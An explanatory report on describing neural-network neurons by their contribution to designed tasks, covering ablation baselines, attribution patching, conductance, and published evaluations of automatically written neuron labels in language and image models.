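# Describing neurons by what they contribute to a task rather than by when they activate

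## Neurons, activations and attribution scores

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on the resulting number, called its activation. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs, but nobody chooses what each neuron will respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards what a neuron does. They usually look at the inputs that make it activate. They can also give the network a task with a known right answer, measure how much each neuron contributed to that answer, and describe the neuron by those contributions.

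Much of this work concerns large language models built on a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them through two alternating kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each position separately, and "neuron" here means a hidden unit of an MLP layer. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) describes an MLP layer's output as the sum of the columns of a matrix called the down-projection. Each neuron has one column, which is weighted by the neuron's activation. A neuron's immediate effect is therefore to add more or less of one fixed vector to what later layers receive. After the last layer, the model produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary,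 and a final step converts these logits into each token's probability of coming next.

### Labels from activations

To label a neuron by its activations, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, records the neuron's activation at every token, and keeps the excerpts where it was highest. A person or another language model then looks for what the excerpts have in common, such as plural nouns, and uses that as the label.

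Sharkey, Batson and colleagues call this the simplest method in their 2025 review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, but identify several faults in it. Interpreters tend to read familiar concepts into the excerpts. Their labels can also depend on the choice of text. The review cites work by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in the activations of BERT, an early language model, depending on which dataset the excerpts came from. Many neurons are also polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated kinds of input, so a label that fits the top excerpts can fail to describe the other inputs that activate the neuron.

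Even a perfect label based on top excerpts would leave out a neuron's effects. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish what causes a component to activate from what its activation does downstream, and top excerpts provide only correlational evidence about the cause. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with verb agreement. After "The keys on the table" the verb should be "are", and after "The key on the table" it should be "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" without affecting which verb the model produces. The plural signal might serve some other purpose, or later layers might not use it.

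An attribution score estimates how much a neuron contributed to a chosen output on a given input or task. The more familiar term "feature attribution" usually refers to dividing the credit for an output among parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a prompt, rather than among neurons. Much of the mathematics is the same.

### Ablation and its baselines

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is ablation, which means replacing its activation with another value, running the rest of the network, and measuring how the output changes. This requires reducing the output to one number, the task metric. In the example above, a natural choice is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Nanda explains in *Attribution Patching* that a difference is preferable to a single logit because it cancels out the effect of parts of the model that raise both candidates equally,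 for example when a verb belongs in that position. When an answer spans several tokens, researchers can add up log-probabilities instead, as *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) does for arithmetic problems.

The replacement value is the baseline, and there are three usual ones:

- zero;
- the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs;
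- the neuron's activation on the other member of a minimal pair, that is, of two inputs that differ in one relevant respect, so that the right answer changes.

Researchers call the third kind activation patching or counterfactual ablation. "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table" form a minimal pair.

Switching a neuron off by setting its activation to zero may move the activation well outside its normal range. If the activation stays near 3 on almost every input, the later layers were trained on values near 3 and never had to handle a zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm that ablation can cause. Deletion removes the information that the activation carried about the input, and only this harm measures what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information, which can put later activations into states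 that never arose in training.

They estimated the size of the problem on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For each attention head and MLP block, they searched for the constant value that did the least damage when it replaced the component's output. Like zero, this constant holds no information about the particular prompt, so any extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zero caused and 33.0% of the damage that the average caused. They also ranked components by importance under each baseline. The ranking from counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from zero and 0.825 with the ranking from the average. These results are a reason to be wary of using zero, but the effect may not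 be the same size for single neurons, which are far smaller than these components.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), however, compared the two methods in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that setting units to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their averages. Whether zero is a safe value seems to depend on the network.

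Replacing an activation with an average, or with its value on another input, has a different limitation, which is often an advantage. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these replacements delete only the information that varies across the inputs and leave what the inputs share. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of swapping activations between "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". The swap can show which components matter for "Paris" rather than "Rome", but not which ones determine that the answer is a city, because that is the same in both prompts.

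### Scoring every neuron with one backward pass

Exact ablation needs a separate run of the model for each neuron at each token. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron-token pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B. Most studies therefore estimate the effect of ablation from a gradient.

Take one neuron on one input and hold everything that feeds into it fixed. Write m(z) for the task metric when the neuron's activation equals z. If a is its actual activation and b is the baseline, the effect of the neuron, as ablation measures it, is

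m(a) − m(b).

The gradient m′(a) is the slope of the metric at the actual activation: how fast the metric rises if one nudges the activation upwards and lets the later layers respond. A first-order Taylor approximation replaces the curve m with the straight line that touches it at a:

m(b) ≈ m(a) + (b − a) × m′(a).

Rearranging gives the score:

m(a) − m(b) ≈ (a − b) × m′(a).

The score is the activation difference times the gradient. When b = 0, this is activation times gradient, which Yamamoto and colleagues use. When b is the activation on the other member of a minimal pair, it is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced and Han and colleagues apply to neurons. Nanda takes the gradient on the altered prompt and estimates the effect of restoring the original activation, whereas Kramár and colleagues take it on the original prompt and estimate the effect of disturbing that activation.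 Both are legitimate, but the gradients on the two prompts can differ, in which case the scores differ too.

Attribution scores are attractive because they take little compute. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, produces the gradient for every neuron in a single backward pass. Scoring neurons on a minimal pair takes two forward passes to collect the activations and one backward pass for the gradients, after which each score is one multiplication. For GPT-2 XL and a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces compute about 30,000-fold for attention heads. The saving is 256 times larger for neurons, because the model has 256 times as many neurons as heads.

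The leading error in the straight-line estimate is half the curvature of m times (b − a)², so it grows with the square of the distance between the activation and the baseline. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinear steps in the rest of the network, after the component being measured. Adding the curvature term to the estimate reduced its error relative to real patching by 72–90% for attention heads and by 56–67% for neurons read before their nonlinear function, but by only 2–7% for neurons read after it. They take this last result to mean that the metric is already close to linear in those activations. Kramár and colleagues read neurons after the nonlinearity for the same reason. In this report, too, a neuron's activation is its value after the nonlinear function and before the down-projection.

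Attribution scores can still underestimate a neuron's effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that if the slope is near zero at the actual activation, the score is small however much the activation matters. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging slopes along a path from the baseline. RelP, another alternative to the plain gradient, treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers. Kramár and colleagues describe a second way the scores fail. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimate orders of magnitude too low. Such misses are worse than false positives, because researchers can check the top-scoring neurons by actually ablating them but won't know to check an important neuron with a low score. Nanda therefore presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses,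 which slower methods then have to confirm.

### Three invented neurons

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the model reads "The keys on the table", which is paired with "The key on the table", and the task metric is logit(are) − logit(is).

| Neuron | Activation on plural | Activation on singular | Gradient | Score, paired baseline | Score, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
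| A | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 9.0 |

The neurons rank C, A, B by activation on the plural sentence, but B, A, C by paired score. Neuron B has the weakest activation of the three, yet giving it the value it has on the singular sentence would cut the lead of "are" over "is" by about 1.6 logits. Neuron A shows that a neuron can activate strongly and follow the right distinction yet have little effect on the answer. It is the one of the three that would be labeled "plural nouns", since its activation is five times as high for "keys" as for "key", but its gradient is tiny and its score is (5.0 − 1.0) × 0.05 = 0.2.

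Neuron C is more awkward. With a zero baseline it comes first by a wide margin, at 6.0 × 1.5 = 9.0, ahead of B and A. With the paired baseline it scores nothing. Neither figure is a mistake. Compared with a silent neuron, C does push the model towards "are". But its activation is just as high on the singular sentence, where "are" is wrong, so it plays no part in telling the two sentences apart. The baseline decides which question the score answers, and for someone studying agreement the paired question is the relevant one. (The 9.0 also rests on a straight line drawn all the way from 6.0 to zero, where the approximation deserves the least trust.)

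Real models contain fixed contributions like C's. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that a constant term favoured the name "John" over "Mary" by about one logit, a third of the total logit difference between the two names in that example.

With an average baseline, the ranking can match either column, depending on which text is averaged. Averaging over just these two sentences gives baselines of 3.0, 0.8 and 6.0 and scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which rank the neurons in the same order as the paired score. If the average comes from ordinary text instead, where C's activation is typically 2.0, C scores (6.0 − 2.0) × 1.5 = 6.0. A study that reports an average baseline needs to state what it averaged over.

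### What a designed task needs

A designed task is a set of inputs built so that the right answer is known and finding it depends on the ability under study. A score can count as a contribution to the right answer only if that answer is known. A metric can also be built without known answers. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* builds its metric from the model's own answers to the two versions of each sum, right or wrong, so the scores explain the model's preference, which may not reflect correct arithmetic.

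The contrast between the two versions should isolate the ability, because any other difference between them can also raise a neuron's score. "Keys" and "key" differ in number, but they are also different tokens, so a neuron that responds to just one of these words could score well on this pair. Using many pairs with different nouns reduces this problem, and Han and colleagues sum each neuron's scores over all the examples in a task. Reversing the pairs also helps. If every noun appears once as the original and once as the altered version, a constant preference for one verb cancels in the average. Good contrasts are harder to find for broader abilities. Li and Janson object that every new task requires human ingenuity, and that suitable pairs may be difficult or impossible to construct for some behaviours.

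The members of a pair have to match in length and wording because a neuron has a separate activation at each token, and subtracting one activation from another makes sense only if the two tokens occupy corresponding places. Han and colleagues discard any pair whose members differ in token length. They then score neurons at the last token before the answer, which leaves out anything a neuron did earlier, such as at the noun. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* instead sums the scores over all positions, and Yamamoto and colleagues keep the highest score.

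Finally, the model has to be able to do the task. If it prefers "is" after "keys", a high score identifies a neuron that favoured "are" in a computation that came out wrong, which is poor evidence about how a model gets agreement right. Han and colleagues keep only the items on which a model answers both versions correctly, and they require these to make up at least 60% of a task's items, where chance would give 25%. Requiring both answers is stricter than scoring each sentence separately, since a model that always chose "are" would get half of the sentences right while ignoring the noun.

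## How well activation-based labels predict a neuron's effects

In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, described in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated slow manual work and became common practice. Other researchers have since tested whether such labels predict when a neuron activates and how the model's output changes when someone alters that activation.

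### How GPT-4 wrote and scored the labels

The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the neuron's five top excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data, with the activation at each token given on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short phrase as the label.
2. GPT-4 then reads the label together with new excerpts, this time without the activations, and predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The simulated activation is the average of these eleven numbers, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 gives to each.
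3. The label's score is the correlation between the simulated and the actual activations.

If s and a are the simulated and actual activations at a token, the correlation is the average, over all tokens, of

((s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s) × ((a − mean of a) / standard deviation of a).

The score equals 1 when the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and it is near 0 when the label is no help. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that Bills and colleagues computed it on ten excerpts per neuron, five containing the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

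An activation-based label and its score depend only on the part of the network that leads up to the neuron, so replacing all the later layers would change neither.

Bills and colleagues also tried a score that does involve the later layers. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, explain this ablation score and adapt it to image networks. The simulated activations replace the real ones, the rest of the network runs as usual, and the researchers measure how far the output moves from the original. They then repeat the measurement with the neuron fixed at its average activation:

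ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the average).

A perfect simulation scores 1, and a simulation that does no better than the neuron's average activation scores 0. On random text, most of the GPT-4 labels scored very close to 0, which means that replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones changed the model's output about as much as fixing the neuron at its average.

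A year later Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the labels by generating many candidates for each neuron and keeping the best. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a larger and newer model from Meta. A version of GPT-4o mini that they had trained for the task wrote 25 candidates per neuron. A second trained model simulated activations from each candidate, and they kept the one whose simulated activations correlated best with the real ones on held-out excerpts. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments, most of them containing "ab", scored 0.86. The automatic labels averaged 0.61, slightly better than the 0.55 average for human-written labels. These labels fit the activations better, but their scores still don't reflect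 what the later layers do.

### Testing the labels against new text

Huang and colleagues took 300 of GPT-4's best labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with scores of at least 0.8. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had labels that scored this high. The team read each label as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on every word or phrase that fits the label, and on no others.

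They had GPT-3.5 list 20 examples that fit the label and put each into a sentence, then checked whether these activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the label. On average, 64% of the fitting phrases activated the neuron (precision), and 50% of the activating phrases fitted the label (recall). The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.56. Pairing labels with random neurons gave an F1 of zero, so the labels do carry information about their neurons.

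Some of the errors have a pattern. One neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" in that position. Another, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", activated about as strongly on words such as "major" and "drastic". In most cases, though, the extra activations had no clear connection with the label, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

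How could labels with scores above 0.8 do so badly? Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, and only an excerpt containing "2001" would reveal it. The neuron's top excerpts never will. If a fraction p of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

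1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

With p at one in a thousand, the mistake goes unnoticed about 99.5% of the time.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, confirmed this weakness more generally. They made correct labels too broad by adding random inputs until each label covered twice as many, then checked whether the score fell. With a uniform sample of inputs, correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons. With a sample that was half top activations and half random inputs, it fell for only 60.3%. Choi and colleagues used an even more uneven mix of 20 top excerpts and 5 random ones, so their average of 0.61 may also be inflated by labels that are too broad.

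Huang and colleagues' test is strict in counting any activation above zero. Bills and colleagues claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant the label accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, so some of the missing recall could come from weak activations that the labels were never meant to cover. The labels can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, pizza ingredients or both.

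### Testing the labels by intervention

Besides testing whether labels predict activations, Huang and colleagues tested whether a neuron with a label such as "years" affects what the model does with years. In their example, the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". They then replace the neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" and let the rest of the model run. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to "2001". This is ablation with a paired baseline, except that they score only whether the answer switches.

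They built two tasks for each of six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. GPT-4 had labeled about 80,000 neurons, 27% of the total, with one of these concepts. One task relied on GPT-2 XL's knowledge of capital cities, and another on subject-verb agreement. They made sure that the model got the answers right, then ran each task on 256 pairs of prompts.

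Since thousands of neurons share a concept like "numbers", the researchers changed many neurons at once, from 1% of a layer up to all of it. They chose the neurons in three ways:

- by GPT-4's score for a label that matches the concept;
- at random;
- by how strongly the neurons activated on words that fit the concept and how weakly on the other words in the prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's labels picked out switched the answer about as often as random neurons did. Numbers were the only exception, and even for numbers, choosing neurons by label worked far worse than choosing them directly by activation. A researcher who wanted to edit how the model handles locations would have gained little by looking up which neurons had location labels.

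This result is stronger evidence against the labels than against using activations to predict a neuron's effects. The best of the three selection methods also used only activations, but it measured them on the words in the task. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this method accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Each label was a short phrase based on five excerpts from text outside the task, and it had lost most of that information.

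Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron switched the answer, and they conclude that single neurons may be the wrong unit to study. But a neuron can contribute to an answer without deciding it. If "2024" leads "2001" by three logits and a neuron supplies half a logit of that lead, changing the neuron won't switch the answer. Their test would count this as a failure, although an attribution score would include the half logit.

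### Where in its range a neuron has its effect

The choice of excerpts may be part of the problem. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the inputs that activate it most. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with known correct answers. They treated each channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image, as a neuron, and averaged over those positions to get its activation.

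The researchers set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each photograph. Loss is higher when the network gives the right answer less probability. The neuron's impact on a photograph is the average of its benefit to accuracy and its benefit to loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. The researchers then took the absolute values of the impacts, so that harm counted as much as help, and added them up in order from the highest activation to the lowest.

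| Photographs counted, from the highest activation down | Share of photographs | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% |

A photograph in the top 15 has nearly nine times the impact of an average one, so these are reasonable examples to look at, but they are too few to account for much of what the neuron does. MILAN, a labelling method for image networks, uses exactly the top 15, so its labels are based on about a quarter of one percent of what the neuron does.

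The zero baseline probably makes the top photographs look more important than an average baseline would, since the intervention changes a neuron most when its activation is far from zero. Language models could still differ from ResNet-50, because a neuron that activates on only a few tokens in a million might have a more concentrated effect. But Choi and colleagues noticed the same problem in Llama. Neurons with high attribution scores for a behaviour sometimes had activations below the top range used to select excerpts, so their labels might not describe what the neurons were doing there.

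Lower activations can also have a different meaning. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. To capture both, Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, which they fit to its activations on all kinds of images. For ResNet-50, this doubled the correlation between simulated and actual activations, from 0.19 with the best earlier method to 0.38. Better predictions of activation also brought better predictions of effect. The ablation score more than tripled, from 0.02 to 0.07, but remained far below 1.

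Another proposal is to assign each concept its own range of a unit's activations. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) computed the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activations on all inputs that belong to a concept, such as sports news. The concept's range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which covers nearly all of those activations. The units are single components of the vector that passes between layers, rather than MLP neurons.

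One experiment tested whether the ranges could help erase one concept without harming the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, it set the 30% of units that activated most for a news category to zero, either always or only when their activation fell within the category's range. Both methods cut accuracy on the target category by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other categories fell by 66 points when the units were always set to zero and by 48 when they were set to zero only within the range. Using the range also did less damage to the model's general ability to predict text.

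That is an improvement, but a loss of 48 points on the other categories suggests that the ranges overlap heavily in this model. The results were better for GPT-2 after training on the same news categories, where the other categories lost 6 points instead of 16. Some of the benefit may also come from changing fewer activations, whatever they encode.

### Describing a unit by its effect on the output

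All these methods still start from inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, instead asked GPT-4o mini to describe units by the output tokens they promote or suppress. The researchers found those tokens in two ways.

The method they call VocabProj needs no text at all. It applies the model's final step directly to the fixed vector that the unit adds, as if there were no layers in between:

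token scores = unembedding matrix × LayerNorm(unit's vector).

LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step, and the unembedding matrix converts the model's internal vector into logits. GPT-4o mini writes the description from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. VocabProj works poorly for units near the start of the model because it skips the later layers.

TokenChange includes those layers. The researchers run 32 random passages through the model, fix the unit at a high activation, run the passages again, and average the change in each token's logit. GPT-4o mini then describes the tokens whose logits changed most.

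The researchers used two tests to compare these descriptions with ordinary labels, which are based on the excerpts that activate a unit most. For the input test, another language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers fixed the unit at high activations while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two random units. GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

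The study covered 2,560 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and several thousand features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. Labels from top excerpts did better on the input test, and descriptions from output tokens did better on the output test, often by wide margins. The refined labels of Choi and colleagues had the best results of any method on the input test but did worse than the descriptions from output tokens on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite work by Paulo and colleagues in which several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score.

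Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. For the SAE features of Gemma-2, a small model from Google, the gain over the best single method was 6–10%. The main reason seems to be that the sources contain different information. One unit activated mainly on text about business and competition but promoted words about war. Neither fact suggests the other, but together they describe a unit that helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The researchers also compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, with one description in each pair based on the top excerpts and the other on the output tokens. In 41 pairs the two descriptions were much the same, in 23 they covered different aspects that fitted together, in 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one, and in 13 there was no clear relation.

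A feature's output tokens can also help find inputs that activate it. The team took 1,850 SAE features that had never activated on a reference dataset and built prompts from their output tokens and descriptions. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream (the vector that passes between layers), but only 9.1% of those from MLP layers.

The tests are fairly easy to pass. A description passes the input test if it gets the direction of the difference right, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that comparing average activations often fails to penalise labels that are too narrow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that longer descriptions may also score better because they give the model that writes the test sentences more chances to include an activating word. On the output test, descriptions of units in MLP layers passed only 45–50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

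The output test also holds units at unusually high activations on prompts with no right answer. It can show which words a neuron would promote when strongly active, but not how much the neuron contributed to a particular correct answer at its normal activation. A designed task lets researchers measure that contribution.

### The case for input-based labels

Oikarinen and colleagues defend labels that describe only inputs. Their argument starts from the fact that one can split a network at any neuron. Write a(x) for the neuron's activation on input x, and r(x) for the activations of all the other neurons in its layer. The network's output is then

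f(x) = g(a(x), r(x)),

where g stands for all the later layers. An input-based label is a readable approximation of a(x). An output-based description approximates the way g changes with the neuron's activation. These are different problems, and a good answer to one need not be a good answer to the other. On this view, Huang and colleagues' intervention test holds the labels to a standard they were never meant to meet.

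This defence is reasonable for some purposes. Someone who wants to use a neuron as a detector, for example to flag text about medicine, needs to know when it activates but not what the model does with the signal. Input-based labels also apply to combinations of neurons that researchers define themselves, which may have no direct effect on the output.

This defence limits what the labels can be used for, however. A label that approximates only a(x) is not evidence about what a neuron contributes, so it gives no basis for choosing which neurons to edit or for explaining why a model gave an answer. Oikarinen and colleagues call output-based explanations "equally important" and hold that an ideal explanation would describe both what activates a neuron and what effect it has. They name the omission of output as perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework.

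The defence also fails for GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. A label that approximates a(x) has to do so for ordinary inputs as well as for the top excerpts, and an F1 of 0.56 among the best-scoring labels is poor by that standard. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measures that penalise labels for being too broad or too narrow, such as F1 or correlation over a uniform sample. In their tests, the mix of top and random excerpts that Bills and colleagues used failed.

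Even an accurate label and an accurate output description would not fully predict the effect of ablating a neuron, because that effect also depends on r(x), the activity of the other neurons. The same activation can determine the answer on one input and make no difference on another, where the other neurons are enough to produce the same answer. Researchers therefore have to measure a neuron's contribution to a given task on that task.

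## Image classification: neuron scores that add up to the prediction

Attribution patching and activation-times-gradient score each neuron separately, so the scores across a layer are not guaranteed to add up to the output they are meant to explain. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) proposed conductance, a score that does add up to the output, in *How Important Is a Neuron?* They tested it on an image classifier and on a model that judges whether a review is positive or negative.

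### Why the gradient at one point can mislead

Suppose a network's output is min(h, 1), where h is a neuron's activation, and h rises from 0 on the baseline to 2 on the actual input. The output rises with h until h reaches 1, then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. The neuron has raised the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at h = 2 is zero, so activation times gradient gives the neuron a score of 2 × 0 = 0. Attribution patching also gives it a score of (2 − 0) × 0 = 0.

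Averaging the gradient over the whole rise from 0 to 2 fixes this. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the rise of 2 gives the full 1.

Activation times gradient can also overstate a neuron's contribution. If the output is max(h − 1, 0) and h rises from 0 to 1.1, the output rises by 0.1. The gradient at the end is 1, so the score is 1.1, eleven times the actual change. Averaging the gradient over the rise in h gives the correct score of 0.1.

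### From pixels to neurons

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had already applied this averaging to a network's inputs, under the name integrated gradients. In an image classifier the inputs are pixel values, and the baseline is usually a black image. Write x for the actual image, x′ for the baseline and F for the output. The path runs through the images x′ + α(x − x′) as α goes from 0 to 1, which with a black baseline means the same picture at increasing brightness. The attribution of pixel i is

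(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over α of ∂F/∂xᵢ,

where ∂F/∂xᵢ is the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. In practice, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points along the path bring the result within 5% of the exact value.

A pixel affects the output through the hidden neurons, and the chain rule of calculus splits its gradient into one term for each neuron y in a layer:

∂F/∂xᵢ = sum over y of (∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ).

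The conductance of neuron y for pixel i keeps only that neuron's term:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average over α of (∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ).

This is the part of the pixel's attribution that flows through the neuron. Adding it up over all pixels gives the neuron's total conductance.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler way to write the total. As α increases, the neuron's activation changes at some rate dy/dα, and the sum over pixels of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂y/∂xᵢ is exactly this rate. The total conductance is therefore

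average over α of (∂F/∂y × dy/dα).

To compute a neuron's score, one brightens the image in small steps, multiplies the change in the neuron's activation at each step by the gradient at that point, and adds up the products.

This form shows why the scores of a layer have the sum property. At each small step, the products for all the neurons in the layer add up to the change in the output. Over the whole path, these changes add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs on the image and on the baseline. Papers on attribution call this property completeness, a word that means something else in work on circuits. The argument works only if every route from input to output passes through the layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information around each MLP layer, so the conductances of that layer's neurons account only for the part of that difference that comes through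 them.

### How a rival score gets the sign wrong

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores: the activation alone, activation times gradient, and internal influence. Internal influence comes from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018). The version that Dhamdhere and colleagues tested averages the gradient along the path and leaves out the change in the neuron's activation.

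A made-up network with one input shows how the four scores differ. The input x rises from 0 to 1, and the three neurons have activations A = 2x, B = x and C = 1 − x. The output is min(A, 1) − 0.4B + 0.2C, which is 0.2 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1.

| Neuron | Activation on baseline | Activation on input | Activation × gradient | Internal influence | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
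| B | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total | | | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Only the conductances add up to the actual rise of 0.4 in the output. Neuron A is the saturated neuron from the first example. Neuron B lowers the output, which its positive activation alone does not show. Neuron C has a positive gradient, so internal influence gives it a positive score. But C is active on the baseline and inactive on the input, and losing its contribution lowered the output by 0.2.

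### Ablating the filters

The image classifier was an Inception network (a 2014 design) trained on ImageNet. Dhamdhere and colleagues treated each filter as a neuron and summed its conductance over all positions in the image. For each of 100 photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, silenced them one at a time, and recorded how far the logit of the network's chosen label fell. They repeated the process with the rival scores. For the sentiment model, a much smaller network with 256 filters that each cover three to six words at a time, they used 100 sentences from film reviews. The table gives the correlation between each score and the effect of silencing a filter.

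| Score | Image classifier | Sentiment model |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation was almost useless for estimating a filter's contribution. Internal influence did reasonably well on images but gave scores with the wrong sign on text. Dhamdhere and colleagues trace the sign error to the model's inputs, lists of numbers representing words. Most of those numbers are negative, and internal influence leaves out the change in the input that would correct the sign.

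Activation times gradient did better than conductance on both models, despite its known faults. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because the score estimates something close to the effect of silencing one filter while leaving the others alone. They are right about the similarity, but silencing a filter is also the most direct way to find out what it contributes alongside the others, and the simpler score estimated that more accurately. Saturation may have been rare among the filters tested, partly because the researchers explained the logit rather than the probability, which flattens out as it approaches 1.

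Next, they silenced filters in order of conductance until the network's prediction changed. This took an average of 3.7 filters out of more than 5,000, and only three of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Silencing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for five photographs. They did not report the same test for activation times gradient, which would have been the more interesting comparison.

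The published version, *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2019), leaves out the ablation study and relies on another kind of test.

### Using the scores to choose features

If a filter consistently matters for bananas, its activation should help to recognise new pictures of bananas. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose four sets of five ImageNet labels, such as five types of boat, and used about 30 photographs per label to find the filters with the highest total score for any label. They then trained a linear classifier on the activations of those filters alone and tested it on about 20 new photographs per label, where guessing would be right 20% of the time.

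| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation × gradient | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |

Conductance led by 12 points with five filters and by about 3 with twenty. The 2019 version adds a text model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. With five filters, conductance reached 86.6% and activation 54.2%, but with twenty filters all four methods scored between 91% and 94%.

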